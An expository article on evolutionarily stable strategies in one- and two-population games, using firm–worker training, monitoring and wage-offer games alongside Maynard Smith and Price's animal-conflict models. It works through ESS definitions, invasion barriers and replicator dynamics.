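# Evolutionarily stable strategies in games between two populations, with firms and workers as the case

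## Games, populations and three workplace examples

An evolutionarily stable strategy is a way of behaving that no rare alternative can displace once nearly everyone in a population follows it. John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced the concept in 1973 to explain how animals fight, and they considered a single population whose members interact with one another. Economists have since used it to study which habits and conventions will last among people who learn by trial and imitation. But many economic interactions are between two distinct populations. For example, firms hire workers, but workers do not hire one another. The 1973 definition does not apply directly to such cases, and theorists have modified it in more than one way.

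The evolutionarily stable strategy builds on an older concept, the Nash equilibrium. Defining them requires a few terms from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

### Payoffs, best replies and equilibria

A game has players, a list of *pure strategies* for each player, who picks one, and a payoff to each player for every combination of picks. A table can show a two-player game in full. In the training game, a worker decides whether to pay for training before taking a job, and a firm decides whether to innovate. The first number in each cell is the worker's payoff, and the second is the firm's.

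| Training game | Innovative firm | Non-innovative firm |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled worker | 5, 10 | −1, 6 |
| Unskilled worker | 3, 2 | 2, 6 |

Sánchez Carrera (2010), in *The Strategic Foundations and Evolutionary Dynamics of Poverty Traps*, modelled firms and workers with a table of this shape. The numbers in all three games are illustrative rather than measured, and they keep the arithmetic short.

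A strategy is a *best reply* if no other strategy earns more against what the other side does. Training is a worker's best reply to an innovative firm, since it earns 5 instead of 3, but against a firm that does not innovate it earns −1 instead of 2. Similarly, innovation earns a firm 10 instead of 6 with a skilled worker, but only 2 instead of 6 with an unskilled one.

A *Nash equilibrium* is a combination of strategies in which each is a best reply to the other, so nobody gains by changing strategy alone. John Nash set out the theory in full in *Non-Cooperative Games* (1951). The training game has two such equilibria in pure strategies. In one, workers train and firms innovate; in the other, neither does. Both are *strict*, which means that anyone who changes strategy alone does worse. At the first, a worker who skips training sees their payoff fall from 5 to 3, and a firm that stops innovating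 falls from 10 to 6. At the second, a worker who trains alone falls from 2 to −1, and a firm that innovates alone falls from 6 to 2. Both sides would be better off at the first equilibrium, but neither has a reason to leave the second on its own.

There is a third equilibrium, and finding it takes *mixed strategies*. A mixed strategy assigns a probability to each pure strategy, and its payoff is the average that results. Write the worker's payoffs as a matrix A, the firm's as a matrix B, and the two mixed strategies as lists of probabilities x and y. The pair (x, y) is then a Nash equilibrium, in the notation of Tuyls, Perolat and colleagues (2017), in *Symmetric Decomposition of Asymmetric Games*, if

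xᵀAy ≥ x′ᵀAy for every alternative x′, and xᵀBy ≥ xᵀBy′ for every alternative y′.

It is strict if both inequalities are strict for every x′ other than x and every y′ other than y.

Nash derived from this a rule that makes mixed equilibria easy to find. In equilibrium, every pure strategy that a player uses with positive probability must be a best reply. The payoff of a mixture is a weighted average of the payoffs of its pure strategies, so if one had a lower payoff than another, the player could do better by shifting probability from the worse to the better. The other side's behaviour must therefore make a player who mixes indifferent among the strategies in her mixture.

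If a firm innovates with probability q, a skilled worker's expected payoff is 5q − (1 − q) = 6q − 1, and an unskilled worker's is 3q + 2(1 − q) = q + 2. These are equal when q = 3/5. If a worker trains with probability p, the firm's expected payoff is 10p + 2(1 − p) = 8p + 2 when it innovates and always 6 when it doesn't. These are equal when p = 1/2. So in the third equilibrium, workers train with probability 1/2 and firms innovate with probability 3/5. The expected payoff is 2.6 for the worker and 6 for the firm.

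If players can use mixed strategies, every game with finitely many players and pure strategies has at least one equilibrium. Nash proved this with a continuous rule that takes any combination of mixed strategies and shifts each player's weights towards the pure strategies that would earn more than the player's current average. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that the rule leaves at least one combination unchanged. In that combination, no player can earn more by switching to any pure strategy, so it is an equilibrium.

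A mixed equilibrium can never be strict. When firms innovate 60% of the time, a worker earns 2.6 by training, by not training, or by any mixture of the two. In *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994), the record of a seminar held when Nash received the Nobel prize, the economist John Harsanyi called mixed equilibria "potentially unstable" because they allow so many best replies. A player loses nothing by switching to another best reply, and so has no incentive to stay at the equilibrium. Harsanyi had partly solved this problem by showing that almost all equilibria correspond to strict equilibria in pure strategies of a different game, in which payoffs fluctuate at random.

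### Mixed strategies as shares of a population

A mixed strategy, taken literally, is an odd description of a worker's behavior, since few people toss a coin to decide whether to spend years in training. Nash offered a more plausible reading, which he called the "mass-action" interpretation, in his 1950 doctoral dissertation. He left it out of his published papers, and hardly anyone knew of it for decades.

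Jörgen Weibull, another speaker in the seminar of Kuhn and colleagues, quoted the passage at length. Nash imagines a population of participants for each position in the game, here one of workers and one of firms. The game is played repeatedly, each time by a worker and a firm drawn at random. The participants need not know the structure of the game or reason about it. They only gather experience of how well each pure strategy does. If the frequency of each strategy in each population is stable, they will learn which strategies do best and use only those. This is the equilibrium rule given above, with frequencies in place of probabilities, so the average behaviour of the populations forms a Nash equilibrium.

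On this reading, the third equilibrium of the training game describes an economy in which half the workers are skilled and 60% of firms innovate. Each worker and each firm plays a pure strategy. These shares make up a *population state*, which is mathematically the same as a pair of mixed strategies.

Biologists reached this interpretation independently. In a contribution to the same seminar, written with the biologist Peter Hammerstein, Reinhard Selten recalled that Maynard Smith and Price did not at first see how their concept was related to Nash's. Textbooks of the time presented mixed strategies as deliberate randomisation, which makes little sense for animals, whereas populations with several inherited types of behaviour are common in nature.

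Nash's argument assumes that frequencies are stable and concludes that they must then be in equilibrium. Bernergård and Wärneryd (2011) observe in *Finite-Population "Mass-Action" and Evolutionary Stability* that he was not very explicit about any process that would bring a population to equilibrium. The economy just described shows why that process matters. If a few more firms happened to innovate, training would pay better than not training, more workers would presumably train, and innovation would become still more attractive. The shares of one half and 60% therefore seem unlikely to last, even though they satisfy Nash's condition.

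### One population or two

Nash gave each position in the game its own population. Maynard Smith and Price used one population playing against itself, which works only for a symmetric game. In such a game, both players choose from the same list of strategies, and swapping the players swaps their payoffs, so one player's payoff matrix A is the transpose of the other's, B. One strategy x then describes the whole population. Tuyls and colleagues write the equilibrium condition as xᵀAx ≥ x′ᵀAx for every x′, which means that x is a best reply to itself.

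Whether a game is played within one population or between two can change its equilibria, even when the payoffs stay the same. Bernergård and Wärneryd use a small game that one can picture as two people meeting at a narrow door. If both push ahead or both hang back, each gets nothing. If one goes first and the other gives way, the first gets 2 and the second gets 1. In a single population whose members can't be told apart, the only equilibrium is for two thirds to go first and one third to give way, since each strategy then earns 2/3. If the same people are divided into customers and staff, and customers meet only staff, two more equilibria appear. In one, all customers go first and all staff give way, and in the other the roles are reversed. Both are strict equilibria. A single population can't reach either, because its members have no way to know which role to take.

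A smaller difference is that a player in a single population cannot meet herself, so the mix of strategies she faces differs slightly from the mix in the whole population. In another of their examples, two players each get 1 if they choose the same strategy and 0 if they do not. If ten people play this game among themselves, five using each strategy, each has nine possible partners, of whom only four use her own strategy. She therefore matches with probability 4/9 and would do better by switching. The even split is an equilibrium in an infinite population but not in any finite one. This problem does not arise with two populations. If six out of ten firms innovate, a worker meets an innovative firm with probability 60% whether or not she trains, because she is not one of the firms.

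Employment is a game between two populations, like the one between customers and staff. Workers choose whether to train and whether to shirk, which are choices the firm doesn't have, and the payoffs of the two sides measure different things. Sánchez Carrera argues that asymmetric games are generally more realistic in economics because people occupy different roles, and gives firms and workers as an example. Tuyls and colleagues explain that using two separate populations assumes players are tied to one role and never need to know how to play the other, whereas a good chess player must be able to play both White and Black. This assumption is a simplification, since a worker may leave her job and found a company, but it is a mild one as long as such moves are rare compared with hiring.

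### The monitoring game

In the second game the worker chooses between working and shirking, while the firm chooses whether to monitor.

| Monitoring game | Firm monitors | Firm does not monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Works | 2, 1 | 2, 2 |
| Shirks | 0, −1 | 4, −4 |

This is the standard "inspection game" with specific numbers. In *Discretionary Sanctions and Rewards in the Repeated Inspection Game* (Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues, 2015), a worker's effort costs her c and brings the firm revenue v. The firm pays her a wage w unless it catches her shirking, and monitoring costs the firm h. Here w is 4, c is 2, h is 1 and v is 6. If a worker shirks and is not monitored, she gets 4 and the firm loses 4. If she is caught, she gets nothing and the firm loses only the monitoring cost of 1. CORE Econ's textbook chapter *The firm and its employees* mentions two real monitoring costs, the supervisors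 whom employers hire and the surveillance equipment they install.

No cell of this table is an equilibrium. Merlone, Orlando and Dal Forno (2024), in *Dynamical inspection game with continuous strategies*, describe the "cycle of retaliations" that shows why. If workers work, a firm saves money by not monitoring. If firms do not monitor, workers shirk. If workers shirk, firms monitor, and then workers go back to work and the cycle repeats.

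That leaves the mixed equilibrium, in which half of firms monitor and a quarter of workers shirk. An employee who works gets 2. If a share m of firms monitor, a shirker expects 4(1 − m), which equals 2 when m is 1/2. If a share s of workers shirk, a monitoring firm expects (1 − s) − s and a trusting firm expects 2(1 − s) − 4s. These are equal when s is 1/4. Workers then get 2 on average and firms 0.5, for a total of 2.5. The total would be 4 if all workers worked and no firms monitored.

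In the general formulas from Nosenzo and colleagues, the equilibrium share of workers who shirk is h/w and the share of firms that monitor is c/w. If work becomes more unpleasant, so that c rises from 2 to 3, monitoring rises from one half to three quarters but, surprisingly, shirking does not change. By Nash's rule, the share of shirkers has to make *firms* indifferent between monitoring and not monitoring, and c does not affect firms' payoffs. In this model, only cheaper monitoring or a higher wage reduces shirking.

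Merlone and colleagues find a mixed-strategy equilibrium hard to interpret when there is just one employer and one employee. They replace the two yes-or-no choices with continuous levels of effort and inspection to study only pure-strategy equilibria. A mixed equilibrium is much easier to interpret with two large populations, because some workers can shirk and some firms can monitor without any individual needing to randomise.

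### The wage-offer game

In the last game, the firm moves first and offers a high or a low wage. The worker's strategy is a rule for responding, either to accept any offer or to reject low ones.

| Wage-offer game | High wage | Low wage |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts any offer | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
| Rejects low offers | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |

The payoffs are from the "Ultimatum Minigame", which Gale, Binmore and Samuelson devised in *Learning To Be Imperfect* (1995) as a simplified form of the Ultimatum Game. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and both get nothing if the other refuses. The high-wage column contains the same pair of numbers twice because the two rules differ only in how the worker would respond to an offer the worker has not received.

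Let a be the share of workers who accept any offer. A firm earns 3a on average from offering a low wage and 2 from offering a high wage, so the low wage is more profitable when a is above 2/3. If any firms offer the low wage, workers who accept it do better than workers who reject it, so in equilibrium all workers must accept. Every firm then does best by offering the low wage. One equilibrium is therefore that all firms offer the low wage and all workers accept it. This equilibrium is strict, because a firm that raised its offer would earn 2 instead of 3, and a worker who refused would earn 0 instead of 1.

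The other possibility is that no firm offers the low wage. Every worker then gets 2 under either rule, so no worker gains by switching rules, however workers are divided between them. Firms will keep to the high wage as long as 3a is no more than 2, which means that at least a third of workers would reject a low offer. Every such state is a Nash equilibrium, and together these states form a line segment in a diagram of population states, as Gale and colleagues show.

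None of the equilibria on that line is strict, not even the one at the end of the line where every worker would reject a low wage and both sides use pure strategies. A firm that cut its offer there would lose 2, but a worker who became willing to accept any offer would earn the same as before.

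## The evolutionarily stable strategy and how it differs from Nash equilibrium

Nash's condition allows ties, such as the one between the two kinds of worker when every firm offers the high wage, but it does not determine whether a tied strategy will spread. Maynard Smith and Price also had to deal with ties when they studied how animals fight. An evolutionarily stable strategy, or ESS, is a Nash equilibrium that also satisfies a rule for breaking ties.

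### Why armed animals fight with restraint

Males of many species fight over mates and territory without using their weapons to full effect. Maynard Smith and Price (1973) gave several examples in *The Logic of Animal Conflict*. Male snakes wrestle without biting. Mule deer crash their antlers together but do not attack an opponent that turns away and exposes its side. The horns of the Arabian oryx point so far backwards that two males have to kneel to fight with them. Such limited fighting is puzzling because the winner of a fight tends to leave more offspring, so natural selection should favour whatever wins.

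The accepted explanation was that unrestrained fighting would injure too many animals and endanger the species. But a snake that did bite would win its fights, and its descendants would spread even if the species suffered. Maynard Smith and Price therefore asked whether restraint could benefit the individual animal.

The idea came from Price, an engineer who had taken up evolutionary genetics in his forties. According to *George Price's Contributions to Evolutionary Genetics* (Frank, 1995), *Nature* accepted his manuscript on antlers and combat in February 1969 on condition that he shorten it, but he never resubmitted it. Maynard Smith, who had refereed the manuscript, later worked out the formal conditions for an ESS during a stay in Chicago, and then looked for Price's article so that he could cite it. In a 1997 interview, *Developing the Evolutionary Stable Strategy theory* (Web of Stories),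 he recalled finding that it had never appeared and having to ask *Nature* for Price's address. He credited Price with the idea in a 1972 book.

Maynard Smith contributed more than this suggests. Grodwohl and Parker (2023), in *The early rise and spread of evolutionary game theory*, report that he solved the computing problems that had frustrated Price, added a second model and wrote the joint paper. Frank points out that the biologist William Hamilton had already used a similar concept, the "unbeatable strategy", in 1967 to explain sex ratios.

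Maynard Smith and Price simulated contests in which two animals take turns to move. At each move an animal can use conventional tactics, use dangerous tactics or retreat. They programmed five strategies:

- *Hawk* always uses dangerous tactics, until it suffers a serious injury or the opponent retreats.
- *Mouse* never uses dangerous tactics, and retreats if the opponent does.
- *Bully* starts with dangerous tactics but backs down if the opponent fights back.
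- *Retaliator* uses conventional tactics but answers a dangerous move with another.
- *Prober-Retaliator* behaves like Retaliator, except that it occasionally tries a dangerous move and carries on if the opponent doesn't hit back.

Each dangerous move had a 10% chance of causing serious injury. An animal gained 60 points for winning, lost 100 for a serious injury, and lost 2 for a scratch. Uninjured animals also gained up to 20 points for the time and energy saved in a short contest. The computer ran 2,000 contests for every pairing. The table gives the average payoff to the row strategy against the column strategy.

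| | Hawk | Mouse | Bully | Retaliator | Prober-Retaliator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −19.5 | 80.0 | 74.6 | −18.1 | −18.9 |
| Mouse | 19.5 | 29.0 | 19.5 | 29.0 | 17.2 |
| Bully | 4.9 | 80.0 | 41.5 | 11.9 | 11.2 |
| Retaliator | −22.3 | 29.0 | 57.1 | 29.0 | 23.1 |
| Prober-Retaliator | −20.1 | 56.7 | 59.4 | 26.9 | 21.9 |

In a population made up almost entirely of one strategy, nearly every opponent uses that strategy, so only the payoffs in its column matter. Among Hawks, a Hawk gets −19.5 and a Mouse gets 19.5, so Hawks decline. Among Retaliators, a Hawk gets −18.1 and a Retaliator gets 29. Restraint therefore benefits the individual, as long as restrained animals hit back when attacked. This result depends on how dangerous the weapons are. Maynard Smith and Price noted that if a single dangerous move caused serious injury 90% of the time, striking first would be advantageous and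 Hawk would be stable.

Maynard Smith and Price called Retaliator an ESS because no other strategy earns more against Retaliator. But Mouse earns just as much. Mice and Retaliators never start a dangerous fight, so each earns 29.0 against its own kind and against the other. Selection therefore doesn't stop Mice from becoming more common by chance, and Prober-Retaliators exploit Mice. If a share m of the population are Mice and the rest are Retaliators, a Retaliator earns 29 and a Prober-Retaliator earns 56.7m + 26.9(1 − m). Once m exceeds about 7%, Prober-Retaliators earn more than Retaliators and take over. Retaliator narrowly fails to be an ESS under the more precise definition that Maynard Smith and Price gave later in the same paper.

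### Three forms of the definition

Consider a large population that plays a symmetric game in random pairs. Write u(x, y) for the payoff of strategy x against strategy y, which is xᵀAy in the earlier notation. Both strategies may be pure or mixed. Almost everyone uses the resident strategy x, and a share ε of the population uses a mutant strategy y. Everyone then meets a mutant with probability ε and a resident with probability 1 − ε, so a resident's expected payoff exceeds a mutant's by

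(1 − ε)[u(x, x) − u(y, x)] + ε[u(x, y) − u(y, y)].

The strategy x is an ESS if, for every mutant strategy y, this difference is positive whenever ε is small enough. *Evolutionary Game Theory* (Weibull, 1995), a standard textbook, uses this definition. The share of mutants below which the difference stays positive is the *invasion barrier* against y.

Maynard Smith and Price stated the definition as two conditions:

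1. u(x, x) ≥ u(y, x) for every y.
2. If u(x, x) = u(y, x) for some y other than x, then u(x, y) > u(y, y).

The first condition requires x to be a best reply to itself. The second applies only to mutants that tie with the residents, and requires the residents to do better against such mutants than the mutants do against each other. Maynard Smith and Price explained that ties need a separate rule because a mutant that does as well as the residents can become more common by chance, until meetings between two mutants are no longer rare. Maynard Smith (1974), in *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts*, then derived the second condition from the expected payoffs in a mixed population, as in the formula above.

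The formula shows that these two forms agree. When ε is close to zero, the first bracket has nearly all the weight, so residents do better than rare mutants if it is positive and worse if it is negative. If it is zero, the whole expression has the same sign as the second bracket, however small ε is. So residents do better than every rare mutant exactly when both conditions hold.

The third form refers to population states and does not mention mutants. It requires that

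u(x, z) > u(z, z) for every z close to x, other than x itself.

If z is the mix of strategies in the population, u(z, z) is the population's average payoff. The inequality therefore means that the resident strategy earns more than the average in every nearby state. Weibull calls this property "local superiority" and credits Hofbauer, Schuster and Sigmund (1979) with the result that it is equivalent to evolutionary stability.

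Suppose a share ε of mutants playing y enters a population playing x, so that the population state is z = (1 − ε)x + εy. The average payoff is (1 − ε)u(x, z) + εu(y, z). Residents earn ε[u(x, z) − u(y, z)] more than this average, which is positive exactly when they earn more than mutants. A strategy that earns more than the average in all nearby states therefore earns more than every mutant that is rare enough, and is an ESS.

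The converse is harder to prove because the invasion barrier can differ between mutants. If some mutants had barriers arbitrarily close to zero, there might be states very close to x in which x did not beat the average. Weibull shows that this cannot happen when the number of pure strategies is finite. It is enough to check mutants that leave out at least one pure strategy that x uses, because any other mutant is a blend of x with one of these and has a barrier at least as high. The mutants to check form a closed and bounded set on which the barrier is positive and continuous, so it has a minimum above zero. This minimum is a *uniform* invasion barrier, which holds against all mutants.

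### Hawk–Dove

The best-known example of an ESS comes from Hawk–Dove, a simplified, one-move version of the 1973 simulation. Two animals compete for a prize worth 2. A Hawk fights for it and a Dove only displays. If two Hawks meet, one gets the prize and the other suffers an injury worth −4, so each gets (2 − 4)/2 = −1 on average. A Hawk that meets a Dove takes the whole prize, and two Doves get 1 each on average.

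| Payoff to the row | Hawk | Dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −1 | 2 |
| Dove | 0 | 1 |

Neither pure strategy is stable, because a Dove among Hawks gets 0 instead of −1 and a Hawk among Doves gets 2 instead of 1. If a share h of the opponents play Hawk, playing Hawk earns 2 − 3h and playing Dove earns 1 − h. These payoffs are equal when h = 1/2, so the only candidate for an ESS is to play Hawk half the time.

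Every strategy earns 1/2 against this one, so every mutant ties with the residents and stability depends on the second condition. Take a mutant that plays Hawk with probability y. A resident earns 3/2 − 2y against the mutant, and the mutant earns 1 − 2y² against another mutant of the same type. The difference is 2(y − 1/2)², which is positive for every y other than 1/2, so playing Hawk half the time is an ESS. For example, pure Hawk mutants lose 1 when they meet each other, whereas a resident loses only 1/2 on average against a Hawk. Pure Dove mutants earn 1 against each other, but a resident earns 3/2 on average against a Dove.

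*Evolutionarily stable strategy* in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics also covers the general rule: if the prize v is less than the loss C from an injury, the stable share of Hawks is v/C. Otherwise everyone plays Hawk. More dangerous fights lead to fewer Hawks. With a prize of 2, raising the loss from 4 to 8 lowers their stable share from a half to a quarter.

As with Nash's mass-action reading, one can picture half the animals as Hawks or every animal as playing Hawk half the time. In his lecture notes *Evolutionary Game Theory*, Weibull (2012) gives a workplace example with the same structure, in which small start-ups have two partners who can each work or shirk. If both work, each gets 3. If one shirks, the shirker gets 4 and the other gets 0, and if both shirk, each loses 1. This game also has a single ESS, in which half the partners shirk. Unlike firms and workers, the partners all belong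 to one population and have the same two choices.

The second model in the 1973 paper also has a mixed solution. In this model, neither contestant can injure the other, and the one who persists longer wins. Both lose more fitness the longer the contest lasts. Maynard Smith and Price found that no fixed length of time is stable, because a mutant that persists slightly longer wins every contest against the residents. If the fixed time is so long that residents lose fitness on average, a mutant that gives up at once also does better. The stable strategy is to choose a time at random, so that the fitness x a contestant is prepared to lose follows the exponential distribution p(x) = (1/v)e^(−x/v), where v is the fitness gained by winning.

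This prediction had some support in nature. In the retrospective *Do Animals Respect Ownership?* (1989), Maynard Smith recalled learning after publication that Geoff Parker had already found dung flies behaving exactly as the theory predicted.

### How large an invasion barrier can be

The definition only requires each barrier to be above zero, but the barrier's size matters a lot in practice. In one coordination game, two people who both choose A get 2 each, two who both choose B get 1 each, and two who choose differently get nothing. Suppose everyone chooses B, and then mutants who choose A enter and make up a share ε of the population. A resident meets another B-player with probability 1 − ε, so residents earn 1 − ε on average, while mutants earn 2ε. Residents do better when 1 − ε > 2ε, which means ε < 1/3.

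All-B therefore resists mutants up to a share of one third, even though everyone would be better off at A. Mutants who choose A only part of the time would need a larger share to do as well as the residents (two thirds if they choose it half the time), so the uniform barrier is one third.

All-A is also an ESS, with a barrier of two thirds. A population at either convention will stay there if only a few people experiment, but it takes twice as many experimenters to upset All-A, the better convention.

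### From strict equilibrium to Nash equilibrium

If both players using the same strategy is a strict Nash equilibrium of a symmetric game, that strategy is an ESS. Every mutant does worse against residents than a resident does, so the first bracket of the formula is positive and no ties arise. All-A and all-B in the coordination game are examples. Every ESS is also a Nash equilibrium when both players use it, because the first condition requires this.

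An ESS need not be a strict Nash equilibrium. The ESS in Hawk–Dove is mixed, and a mixed equilibrium is never strict. A pure strategy can also be an ESS without being strict. *Evolutionary Stability Against Multiple Mutations* (Ghatak, Rao and Shaiju, 2012) gives a game in which both players get 0 unless both use the first of two strategies, in which case each loses 1. If everyone uses the second strategy, a mutant does as well against the residents as they do against each other. But mutants lose 1 when they meet each other, while residents get 0 against mutants, so the second strategy is an ESS.

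Not every Nash equilibrium is an ESS. In a version of the coordination game where A earns 1 against everything, while B earns 1 against A and 2 against B, everyone using A is a Nash equilibrium because nobody gains by switching alone. But if a share ε switches to B, these mutants earn 1 + ε on average, while those who stay with A earn 1. The mutants do better however small ε is, so the invasion barrier is zero and all-A is not an ESS.

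In this game A is *weakly dominated* by B, which never earns less than A and sometimes earns more. Weibull shows that no weakly dominated strategy can be an ESS. At a Nash equilibrium, a dominating strategy ties with the resident strategy, and the resident cannot then do better against the dominating strategy than that strategy does against itself.

A Nash equilibrium can fail to be evolutionarily stable even when the game has no dominated strategies. The original coordination game has a mixed equilibrium in which people choose A with probability 1/3, and every strategy earns 2/3 against this mixture. Mutants who always choose A get 2 against each other, while residents average 2/3 against them, so the mutants spread.

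Some games have no ESS, although every symmetric game with finitely many strategies has a Nash equilibrium in which both players use the same strategy. The mathematician John Haigh proved in an appendix to Maynard Smith's 1974 paper that games with two pure strategies always have an ESS, leaving aside trivial games in which a player's own choice makes no difference. Roughly, either some pure strategy resists the other, or each does better when it is rare, as in Hawk–Dove, and then a mixture is stable. Games with three pure strategies may have no ESS.

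Rock–paper–scissors is the usual example. A win pays 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. The only Nash equilibrium is to play each strategy with probability 1/3. This mixture earns 0 on average against any opponent, and any strategy earns 0 on average against itself, since every win for one side is a loss for the other. Mutants who always play rock therefore do as well as the residents, however many of them there are. The second condition requires the residents to do strictly better, so the mixture is not evolutionarily stable.

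A strategy is *neutrally stable* if no mutant earns more than the residents as long as mutants are rare enough. The definition is the same as that of an ESS, except that u(x, y) may equal u(y, y) in the second condition. Every ESS is neutrally stable, and every neutrally stable strategy is a Nash equilibrium when both players use it. Selection does not help mutants invade a neutrally stable strategy, but it may not remove them either. In the 1973 table, Retaliator is neutrally stable but not an ESS, so Mice can accumulate by chance and open the way for Prober-Retaliators.

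Whether the even mixture is an ESS in rock–paper–scissors depends on the payoff from a draw. Cressman and Apaloo (2016), in *Evolutionary Game Theory*, consider a version in which each player loses a little in a draw. Mutants who always play rock then do badly against each other, and the even mixture is an ESS. If each player instead gains a little in a draw, these mutants do well against each other, and the mixture isn't even neutrally stable. The Nash equilibrium is the same in both versions as in the standard game.

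### Selection in place of foresight

Nash equilibrium was originally a concept for players who reason about each other. In his Web of Stories interview, Maynard Smith said that in the classical approach each player assumes the opponent is clever and works out what a clever opponent would do. He described an animal as "probably as thick as two planks". The theory of the ESS does not require animals to think, because strategies that lead to more offspring become more common. Maynard Smith (1974) could also compare all outcomes by their effect on the number of offspring, whereas game theorists who study people have to put money, injury and death on one scale of preferences.

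Nash equilibrium is closer to an ESS than it looks, because Nash's mass-action interpretation also doesn't assume that players reason. The difference is that Nash's condition considers only one individual who changes strategy, whereas an ESS must also withstand a small group that has already changed. In economic terms, Weibull describes an ESS as a convention. People who follow it have no reason to leave, and those who experiment with something else do worse, so they have a reason to return.

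Like Nash's condition, the definition of an ESS does not explain how a population arrives at its strategy. *Game theory in biology*, a 2023 review, describes ESS analysis as a way to search for the stable endpoints of evolution without detailed assumptions about genetics. Replicator dynamics provide part of the missing explanation by tracking how the shares of strategies change over time.

An ESS can give a population a lower average payoff than another strategy would. In Hawk–Dove the average payoff at the ESS is 1/2, but it would be 1 if all animals were Doves. In the contest of persistence the average payoff is zero, because on average animals lose as much by persisting as they gain by winning. Maynard Smith pointed out that the group would do best if its members gave up after a very short random time, but selection among individuals does not produce that outcome.

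Weibull reports a limited exception. If both players always receive the same payoff, a strategy is evolutionarily stable exactly when any small change by the whole population would lower the average payoff. In the coordination game, a population in which a share a chooses A earns 2a² + (1 − a)² on average. This average falls below 1 as a rises slightly above zero, and exceeds 1 only when a is above 2/3. All-B therefore earns more than any nearby state, although all-A would earn twice as much.

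Mutants who recognise each other could invade a population in which everyone plays B, by choosing A among themselves and B with everyone else. Weibull discusses such mutants under the name "secret handshake", which he takes from the economist Arthur Robson. The mutants earn 1 against residents and 2 against each other, while residents always earn 1. These are the payoffs of the modified game above, in which even a tiny share of B could invade a population playing A. So whether an inefficient convention counts as stable can depend on which mutants one considers.

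### The premises and how well they hold

The definition assumes a large population, opponents who meet at random, rare mutants and only one mutant strategy at a time. None of these assumptions holds exactly for animals or people.

Weibull gives two reasons for requiring a large population. Individuals should not be able to influence how others will treat them, and a single mutant should not exceed the invasion barrier. In a population of n, the smallest possible share of mutants is 1/n, so a barrier below that offers no protection. Since an ESS has a uniform barrier, some finite population is large enough to keep a single mutant of any strategy below it.

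A further problem is that a single mutant never meets itself. In a Hawk–Dove population of 101, suppose 100 residents play Hawk half the time and one mutant always plays Hawk. The mutant meets only residents and earns 0.5. A resident meets the mutant once in every hundred encounters, which lowers its average to 0.49. The mutant therefore does better than the residents, even though they use an ESS. But with three such Hawks the payoffs are equal, and with four or more the residents do better. In a larger population, the payoff differences shrink towards zero.

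Animals live among relatives and people deal mainly with those who resemble them, so matching is often not random and similar individuals meet more often than chance would predict. Suppose that in the coordination game mutants who choose A meet each other with probability r, however rare they are. They earn 2r, while the B-playing residents earn nearly 1. If r is above 1/2, a few mutants can invade all-B, even though it is a strict equilibrium. The layout of a population can have a similar effect. Encyclopedia of Mathematics mentions models in which players on a grid imitate their most successful neighbour. Cooperation can survive in these models even when defecting yields more in any single encounter.

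The rival explanation for restraint in animal fights was Hamilton's proposal that animals hold back because they might injure relatives. Frank objects that this requires groups to differ genetically from each other more than they often do, whereas the argument of Maynard Smith and Price works among strangers. Where relatives do interact, one can build the pattern of who meets whom into the payoffs. *Half a century of evolutionary games*, the introduction to a 2023 journal issue on the subject, notes that the theory now extends to populations divided into groups. However, the conclusions can change when matching is not random, so random matching is a premise to check in each application.

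Mutants are not always rare, either. Maynard Smith and Price observed that young, old, sick and injured animals may behave like Mice for non-genetic reasons. Their share could easily exceed the 7% at which Prober-Retaliators displace Retaliators. It is best to calculate the barrier and compare it with the expected disturbances. A population at all-B in the coordination game can withstand a good deal of experimentation, but even a small disturbance could dislodge an ESS with a barrier of 1%.

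The definition of an ESS assumes that only one mutant strategy appears at a time. This assumption matters most for mixed strategies, as Weibull illustrates with Hawk–Dove. If 94% of the population plays the ESS, which is to play Hawk half the time, while 2% always plays Hawk and 4% always plays Dove, then opponents play Hawk 49% of the time. A pure Hawk earns 0.53, more than the 0.52 earned by residents playing the ESS, while a pure Dove earns 0.51.

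Ghatak and colleagues therefore propose a stricter definition, which requires the resident strategy to do better than each of several mutants that enter together. They prove that a strategy that passes this test against any two mutants passes it against any number. But they prove that only pure strategies can pass. A mixture can't earn more than every one of its pure strategies, so if they all enter as mutants, at least one does no worse than the mixture. Hawk–Dove has no stable strategy under this definition.

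This seems too strict for most purposes. The mutants in Weibull's example earn about 0.517 on average, less than the residents' 0.52. Any combination of mutants whose total share is below the uniform barrier also earns less on average than the residents. The Hawks gain only because there are too many Doves, and they lose their advantage once half the opponents play Hawk again. Cressman and Apaloo point out that under the replicator dynamics an ESS is stable even when several pure mutants invade together.

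The second condition depends on mutants sometimes meeting other mutants. In a single population, they do so in a share ε of their encounters, and these encounters break the tie in payoffs in Hawk–Dove. Workers meet only firms, so as long as all firms offer the high wage, workers who would accept a low wage earn the same payoff as workers who would refuse it.

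## Evolutionary stability and replicator dynamics in one population

The definition of an ESS compares payoffs at a single moment. Rare mutants earn less than the residents, so presumably they become rarer, but this depends on how payoffs change behaviour and on whether the mutants keep using the same strategy as their numbers change. Taylor and Jonker (1978), in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics*, noted that biologists often made claims about populations away from an ESS, and sometimes simulated them, but that nobody had tried to work out the dynamics systematically. They proposed what is now called the replicator equation. A static test is still useful because it is often easy to check, but Sandholm (2007) argues in *Evolutionary Game Theory* that only an explicit model of change can show when the test captures resistance to invasion.

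### The replicator equation from reproduction

Taylor and Jonker imagined a large population in which each individual uses one pure strategy for life and passes it on to its offspring. Let nᵢ be the number of individuals who use strategy i, N the size of the population and xᵢ = nᵢ/N the strategy's share. Write u(i, x) for the payoff of pure strategy i when the population state is x. If payoffs measure births minus deaths per individual, then

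dnᵢ/dt = nᵢ u(i, x).

The whole population grows at the average of these rates, which is u(x, x). The growth rate of a fraction is the growth rate of its numerator minus that of its denominator, so

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ[u(i, x) − u(x, x)].

Under the replicator equation, a strategy's share grows if it earns more than the average and shrinks if it earns less. Adding the same amount to everyone's payoff changes nothing, and doubling all payoffs only doubles how fast the shares move.

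In Hawk–Dove, a Hawk earns 2 − 3h and a Dove earns 1 − h when the share of Hawks is h. The replicator equation becomes dh/dt = h(1 − h)(1 − 2h), so the share of Hawks rises when it is below 1/2 and falls when it is above. In the coordination game, where players earn twice as much when all choose A as when all choose B, the share choosing A follows da/dt = a(1 − a)(3a − 1). This share rises towards 1 if it starts above 1/3, the invasion barrier of all-B, and falls towards 0 if it starts below.

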